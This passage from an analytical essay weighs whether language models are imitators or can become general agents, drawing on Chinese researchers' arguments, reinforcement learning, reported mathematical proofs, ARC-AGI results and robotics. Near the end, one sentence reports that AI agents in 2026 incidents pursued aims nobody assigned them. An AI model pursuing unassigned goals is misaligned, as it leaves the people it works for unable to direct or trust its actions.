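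Some Chinese philosophers and linguists have also criticized language models as mere imitators, without mentioning the parrot. Xu Yingjin, a philosopher at Fudan University, argued in *“常人”“自欺”与聊天软件* (2023) that ChatGPT owed its success to the sheer quantity of human text and could only imitate existing patterns of dialogue. In *缺乏知识图谱构建能力的ChatGPT* (2023), he traced its invented facts to a difference in logic. He wrote that people can clearly distinguish what they know from what they don't, while ChatGPT at best simulates human knowledge statistically. He hoped its defects would spur Chinese developers to build a general AI without them. The linguist Feng Zhiwei, in the 2024 forum *辛顿·乔姆斯基·语言学发展多人谈*, insisted that machines and people do not learn language in the same way. He may well be right, but systems that learn differently can still acquire the same abilities.

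Direct critics of Zhu are hard to find. Chinese scientists who expect more from language models usually state their own position without mentioning him, and few established authors seem to have discussed whether ChatGPT is a crow or a parrot. The linguist Yuan Yulin has written a detailed defence of language models, but he argues against Western critics, including Emily Bender and her "stochastic parrot".

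### Yuan Yulin's difficult sentences

Yuan (2025), in *从三种复杂句看ChatGPT是不是随机鹦鹉?* ("Is ChatGPT a stochastic parrot, judging by three kinds of complex sentence?"), tested ChatGPT on sentences that people can only understand by working out the meaning. A language model that strings words together without regard to meaning should fail on such sentences.

Yuan first tested ChatGPT on ambiguous references. In an English passage about the development of tunnelling machines, ChatGPT took "it" to mean the machines. Yuan pointed out that "it" is singular and "machines" plural, and ChatGPT corrected its answer to the development of the machines. He also gave it a Chinese sentence about Tolkien's opposition to "writing a biography for himself". Yuan counted three possible meanings; ChatGPT found two and correctly identified the more common one.

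The next test used garden-path sentences, which lead readers into a wrong interpretation and force them to start again. ChatGPT understood the title of a 1982 Chinese pop song that, read word by word, seems at first to describe passing through a person but turns out to be about a hand in someone's hair. It misread a line by the writer Lin Jinlan, which means roughly that the speaker's mouth is among the mouths cursing you. ChatGPT thought somebody was directing the abuse from behind the scenes. Yuan excused the mistake because many human readers had also found the line baffling.

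The last group contained clauses nested inside other clauses. ChatGPT translated a chain of the type "we know they know we know they are lying" and correctly answered that they were lying. When Yuan replaced "know" with *yiwei*, a Chinese verb for "think" that often suggests the belief is false, ChatGPT missed that suggestion. It struggled most with clauses packed into the middle of a sentence. One example, from a linguist's book, lacked a verb. ChatGPT called it grammatical but supplied the missing verb when it listed who did what to whom.

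Yuan concluded that ChatGPT understands the linguistic meaning of sentences, but perhaps not the feelings and intentions behind them, and that it lacks the bodily experience people connect with words. His results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the model does not process meaning at all. They are less useful for measuring how much it understands, because he reports single conversations, steered ChatGPT towards the answer in some of them, and did not put the same questions to a group of people. The song is also so famous that the training text may have included explanations of it.

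His conclusion leaves much of Zhu's argument unanswered, because Zhu objected that a parrot cannot connect words with objects and causes in the world. Yuan addresses this objection in *ChatGPT等语言大模型到底做对了什么？* (2025) ("What did ChatGPT and other large language models actually get right?"). He argues that people act in the world and then write about it, so their writing contains an approximate model of the world that a network can learn.

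Yuan took the first 500 sentences with the word "table" from a Chinese corpus and picked out 33 to show how much a reader can learn from text. From these alone, a reader can learn that tables have legs and drawers, that people eat, write and play table tennis on them, that hitting your head on one causes a bump, and that a vase on top may break if somebody knocks the table. Thousands more sentences would add the rest. Similarly, he argues that a language model cannot feel hunger but can learn what causes it and what it does to people, as someone blind from birth can learn which things are red.

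Yuan also answers Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who rejects the language-model route to AGI. LeCun welcomed research indicating that the human brain handles language and reasoning in separate networks, and an experiment in which GPT-4 correctly predicted the results of everyday actions, such as boiling water, only about 60% of the time. Yuan replies that texts contain knowledge about the world even if people do not think in language. He also cites the response that 60% accuracy without special training already indicates a partial world model. He concludes that language models can still lead to AGI, but concedes that much human knowledge is not in words and that training on video therefore matters.

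This is a serious answer to Zhu. The causal links between traffic lights, cars and crossings are described throughout human writing, and a model doesn't need to observe a junction to learn them. But Yuan already knew what a table is when selecting the sentences about tables, so they show only that the text contains the information. Experiments are needed to find out whether a network extracts it. The first crow to use a car also discovered something that no crow had told it, and a model that learns only from existing text cannot test a new idea against the world.

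### What the builders expect

Companies that build Chinese models are trying to remove that limitation. On 10 January 2026, some of their leading researchers spoke at AGI-Next, a Beijing conference organised by Tsinghua University and Zhipu. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) is an abridged translation of their remarks.

Tang Jie intended to keep scaling, but called it the "dumbest way" to make progress. He warned that a developer who expanded the training data from 30 to 100 terabytes might spend a billion or two and get very little back. Current models, he said, were still weak at combining the senses, remembering, and learning continuously. He was confident that a new paradigm would emerge in 2026. His view of scale is close to Zhu's, although Tang expected the new paradigm to grow out of work on large models.

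He also described how Zhipu had taught its models to program. When users asked GLM-4.5 to recreate the computer game *Plants vs. Zombies*, its code was full of bugs. Zhipu then collected many programming environments in which a model could write code and learn from whether it worked. A model trained this way learns from the results of its own attempts as well as from what people have written. The crow also learned by trying things with its nut, but the model does so inside a computer and can make far more attempts.

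Yao Shunyu, who moved from OpenAI to Tencent, thought that autonomous learning had already begun and would advance gradually. He gave the example of the coding tool Cursor, whose makers retrained its models every few hours on new data from users. He saw no sign of a slowdown in models sold to businesses. Developers were making them larger and training them on more real tasks, without much radical innovation.

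The model builders criticize China's research culture much as Zhu does. Yao said Chinese researchers preferred safe problems and cared too much about rankings, and that too few people in the country were willing to take big risks on new paradigms. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave more weight to hardware. He estimated that America had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China, and put the chance of a Chinese company leading the world in three to five years at 20%.

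In *The Road to AGI May Have Been Wrong From the Start*, a 2026 essay from Tencent Research Institute, Wang Peng makes a complaint similar to Zhu's about American storytelling. He calls the language-model route a "narrative choice" that fear, capital and rivalry between states have locked in. He adds that demand for computing power grows exponentially while the supply of electricity grows only linearly. The way the industry chose this route does not, however, determine whether it leads to AGI. Wang's preferred alternative also differs from Zhu's. He praises specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a task Zhu would call small. Wang cites the caution of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who he says forecasts AGI in five to eight years.

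At AGI-Next, Lin came closest to Zhu's idea of a general agent. He said that an agent working on its own for a long time gets only very general instructions, so it has to decide for itself what to do and improve as it works. Zhu also says a general agent must set its own tasks. Zhu thinks this requires a system of values built into the architecture, whereas Lin thought developers could get there by continuing to make models more capable, for example through scaling.

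## Where the two sides part, and the evidence

Lin and Zhu disagree about whether a system that begins by imitating people can do anything else, how much data intelligence needs, and whether a language model can find goals and act in a world that nobody has explained to it.

### After imitation

The first stage of a language model's training, called pretraining, is imitation in an exact sense. The network reads a text up to some point and gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the sum of

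−log p(next token | text so far)

over the whole body of text, where "next token" is the one the writer actually used. The only way to improve this score is to predict people better.

Since 2024, developers have added a long stage of reinforcement learning on results that a program can check. They give the model a problem, such as a calculation with a known answer or software that has to pass certain tests. The model writes a batch of attempts, and a checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. Training makes the steps in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable. The aim is now to raise the average reward, and a method that no person has written down earns the full reward if it works. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, was given no human examples of reasoning after pretraining. During reinforcement learning, its score on a difficult American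 school mathematics contest rose from about 16% to over 70%.

In 2017 Zhu wrote that data from observation teach a system which things occur together, while data from experiments connect actions with their results and can teach it causes. Reinforcement learning gives a language model experimental data, though mostly from actions inside a computer.

Reinforcement learning still starts from imitation, because it can't reinforce right answers that a model never produces. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University gave models hundreds of attempts at each problem. The versions from before reinforcement learning solved at least as many problems as the later versions. They concluded that the training had made good solutions more frequent without adding new ways of reasoning. This supports Zhu, but it comes from an early period of such training and from problems that people had already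 solved.

Open problems are a better test, because the training text contains no solution to copy. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, attributes them to an unreleased internal model. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns equations of the form xᵢ − xⱼ = bᵢⱼ (mod p). Suppose that some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations. The conjecture states that, for a large enough p, finding values that satisfy even 1% of them is NP-hard, which puts it in a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step and so reject text that only looks like a proof.

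The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, Aaronson (2026), quotes her first reaction, that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". Such a code is a redundant way of writing down a solution, so that checking a few places reveals whether the whole is nearly valid. Earlier attempts used two known codes, the long code and the Hadamard code, and got stuck. After several weeks of study with Khot and others, Moshkovitz described the new construction as "Hadamard with a noise test", according to Aaronson (2026) in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*. That places it closer to existing work than she first thought, but human mathematicians also build new things out of old ones. She also complained that many citations were irrelevant and that the paper invoked earlier results without explaining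 why they applied. These faults make the write-up somewhat parrot-like, but the proof is correct.

Imitation is an even worse explanation for results that experts did not expect, because a system that merely repeated the prevailing opinion would have gotten them wrong. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that a model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many researchers had assumed in their proofs. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a standard logic problem with n true-or-false variables, and holds that solving it always needs time that grows like 2 to the power cn, for some fixed c above zero. By Aaronson's account, the new algorithm takes roughly exp(n/√log n) time, which contradicts the hypothesis because n/√log n eventually drops below any fixed multiple of n. The release also contained a positive answer to the Unitary Synthesis Problem, a question about quantum computers that Aaronson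 and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007. Aaronson writes that most specialists had expected the opposite.

Mathematics suits this kind of training because a program can check the answer. Most paid work is harder to check. The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and animation, and people judge whether the results are at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. That figure is more than a year old, and models have improved since. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), its 5.2 models are better at coding, reasoning and vision. Before their release, they solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and helped engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise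 have been infeasible. This work is too varied to count as one small task.

Zhu replies that success in language or examinations is not understanding of the physical and social world. This is a fair point about theorems, which Lean can check without reference to physical objects or people, and about software work, which needs no body. But it defends only his complaint that the models' words have no connection to the world, not his charge that the models merely repeat. The new proofs show that a system that starts by imitating can go on to find things nobody has told it. They do not settle whether it understands anything outside the text.

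Anthropic reports that its 5.2 models designed three working electronic devices from scratch, which is some evidence of physical knowledge, since a circuit has to obey physics. Stronger evidence against Zhu would be a model that discovered an unknown regularity in the physical world through its own experiments and then used it. It would count strongly against his opponents if progress stopped on every task where nobody can reliably check the answer.

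### Evolution's share

Whether the crow fits Zhu's slogan "small data, big task" depends on whether one counts the data from evolution. In 2017 he admitted that the crow does not start from nothing. He assumed that an intelligent system already has basic equipment and drives, and asked whether evolution had refined these with a great deal of data, by eliminating the animals that did badly. He agreed that this idea had some merit. He wrote that three processes shape intelligence: evolution over hundreds of millions of years, culture over thousands, and individual learning over decades. AI research usually considers only individual learning.

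Defenders of language models use the same point. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has called pretraining a "crappy evolution". If he is right, the fair comparison is between the crow's few attempts and the number of examples a trained model needs for a new task, not all the text the model was trained on.

Large language models do train on far more words than a child hears. An English-speaking child hears roughly two to seven million words a year, so fewer than 100 million by age 13. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. At the usual three quarters of an English word per token, that is 27 trillion words, about 270,000 times what the child has heard.

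But children take in more than words. Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and received about two megabytes a second through the eyes. This comes to around 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as the training text of a large model. Much of this visual data is repetitive, and children born blind also learn to speak, so sight cannot explain the whole difference.

Language models can also do well with little training text. In 2023 the BabyLM Challenge, a competition for language models, limited entrants to 100 million words. On a test of English grammar, the best entries matched Llama 2, which Meta had trained on two trillion tokens. Learning grammar evidently takes much less text than learning a broad range of facts.

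The comparison between pretraining and evolution is also weak because evolution passes on far less information. A crow's genome contains about a billion base pairs, which can hold at most about 250 megabytes. The largest Qwen3 model has 235 billion parameters, which take up 470 gigabytes at two bytes each, almost two thousand times as much. A crow therefore cannot inherit a large store of facts. It can inherit senses, drives and an effective way of learning, which are the things Zhu wants engineers to design. Pretraining gives a model an immense amount of knowledge that people have collected and written down, so it resembles culture at least as much as evolution, and crows have very little culture to learn from.

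A trained language model can still learn from a few examples. OpenAI showed in 2020 that GPT-3 could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in the prompt, the text a user types in. If a user makes up three words and a plural for each, then adds a fourth word, the model can supply its plural. The model's parameters do not change. It calculates the next token from text that includes the examples, so what it learned is lost when the conversation ends unless somebody saves them.

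ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, tests a similar ability. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must find the rule and apply it to another grid. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning score in the annual competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. The leaderboard uses different puzzles, so this score is not strictly comparable with the winning scores, but it suggests that making models larger is not the only way to get them to learn from few examples.

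The strongest evidence for Zhu's view would be an agent that became broadly competent with no more experience than a child has and without a pretrained language model inside it. If pretrained models could regularly learn skills that their training text does not cover, as quickly as animals do, his objection to the amount of data they need would be much weaker, because it would then concern only the expense of training them.

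### Finding a goal

In 2023, language models still did worse than children when a task called for an unusual use of an ordinary object. In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) asked children, adults and models how to draw a circle without a compass. The choices were a ruler, which people associate with compasses, a teapot with a round base, and an irrelevant object such as a stove. The models were good at saying which objects belong together but worse than the children at choosing the teapot, although GPT-4 came fairly close.

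Models have also improved at finding causes since they failed with the blicket machine in 2022. In 2025 Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues let language-model agents experiment with a version of the machine. The agents usually found the blickets when any one of them could start the machine, but had trouble when it took two together. Adults tend to have the same trouble, while young children are better at considering this less common rule.

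ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests exploration more directly. It consists of small video games. At every step the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Nobody tells it what the cells represent, what the actions do or how to win. The score compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number people need when they first see the game. An agent gets 100% if it finishes every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

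In spring 2026, scores on ARC-AGI-3 looked like good evidence for Zhu. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%. By July the best verified score was 7.78%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one move to the next. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal reports that in the latest results, from 4 December, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without one, while Claude Fable 5.2 led under standard conditions with 81.2%.

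The adapter is not an unfair advantage, because a crow remembers on its second attempt what it was thinking on its first, while a model under standard conditions keeps only the notes it wrote. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 improved once it could retain its reasoning and compress a long history.

Zeng and colleagues gave their models more help through software called Schema, which has a language model write the mechanism of a game as a program, test the program against what happens, and use it to plan. In July, a combination of two Claude models using Schema scored 99% on the public games. The models' parameters had not changed, so this result supports Zhu's view that the organisation of a system matters as well as its training. But two months later, ARC Prize observed Astra, working without Schema, turning unfamiliar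 games into compact sets of logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to keep track of them. Astra had constructed, for the length of a game, both a model of the world and a mechanism for causes, which Zhu says language models lack.

A game of coloured squares is still much simpler than a street, where events do not wait for the agent to act and a mistake can kill someone. ARC Prize (2026) keeps some of the games hidden so that nobody can memorise them, but developers can train their models on other games of the same kind. The games' designers also choose the goals, and an agent that discovers those goals does not necessarily have any of its own. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents pursued aims that nobody had assigned to them, but these aims arose during particular tasks, whereas Zhu requires stable values that carry over between tasks and agree with human ones.

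To satisfy Zhu, an agent would have to spend months without instructions, take up worthwhile tasks, and keep the same priorities when its surroundings changed. Lin's view would be weaker if pretrained agents drifted or did nothing under those conditions while an agent with a built-in system of values did well.

Results from robotics count against the idea that training on text is useless in a physical setting. In April 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence presented π0.5, a robot control system built on a model trained on pictures and text. Its developers had collected data in about 100 homes. In homes that were not in that data, the robot put dishes in the sink and tidied bedrooms, though it made mistakes and people told it what to do. In November 2026 Anthropic reported substantial progress on robotics evaluations with its 5.2 models. However, clearing a table on request does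 not show that a robot can decide for itself that the table needs clearing.

### The walnut as a test

Zhu's story can be turned into a test for a machine. Testers put a small robot in a city it has never seen and let it recharge from capsules that it cannot break open. They tell it nothing about cars or what the capsules contain. It gets twenty capsules, and the test ends if a car destroys it. Once it succeeds, the testers move it to a new crossing where the lights change in a different order.

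A language model would have an unfair advantage, because it has probably read about crows that use cars as nutcrackers. The testers should therefore replace the cars and traffic lights with unfamiliar things that have the same causal roles, such as a heavy press that comes down at irregular intervals and a coloured lamp that changes a few seconds before the press stops. This would also show whether a robot understands the lamp or merely reacts to the press, because a robot that understands the lamp can prepare to move when it changes instead of waiting for the press to stop. The film of crows at crossings doesn't show whether the crows understand the traffic lights or merely react to the cars.

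| Part of the task | What systems have done | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Find out what is worth doing | GPT-6.2 Astra worked out the unstated goals of the ARC-AGI-3 games | The designers had given each game a goal |
| Learn in a few trials | GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than the median person | The games allow failed attempts |
| Use an object for a new purpose | Zhu's 2015 program chose a wooden leg to crack a nut | People supplied the objects and the job |
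| Work out what a signal controls | Language-model agents found the blickets under a simple rule | They struggled when two causes had to combine |
| Transfer the skill to a new place | π0.5 did housework in unfamiliar homes | It had trained on data from about 100 others |
| Cross the road safely | Delivery robots cross streets | Engineers gave them the task and the means to do it |

Different systems have done versions of every part of the crow's task, usually with help that the crow did not have. No machine is known to have done the whole task in one body without instructions. The crow is also more efficient, using a fraction of a watt, while ARC Prize spent almost $19,000 on the run in which Astra scored 99.9%.

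If a robot built around a language model passed, Zhu could hardly dismiss the result as success in an examination. If it failed and BIGAI's Tong Tong passed in the same body without a language model, he would have evidence for his argument, which his parable cannot provide.
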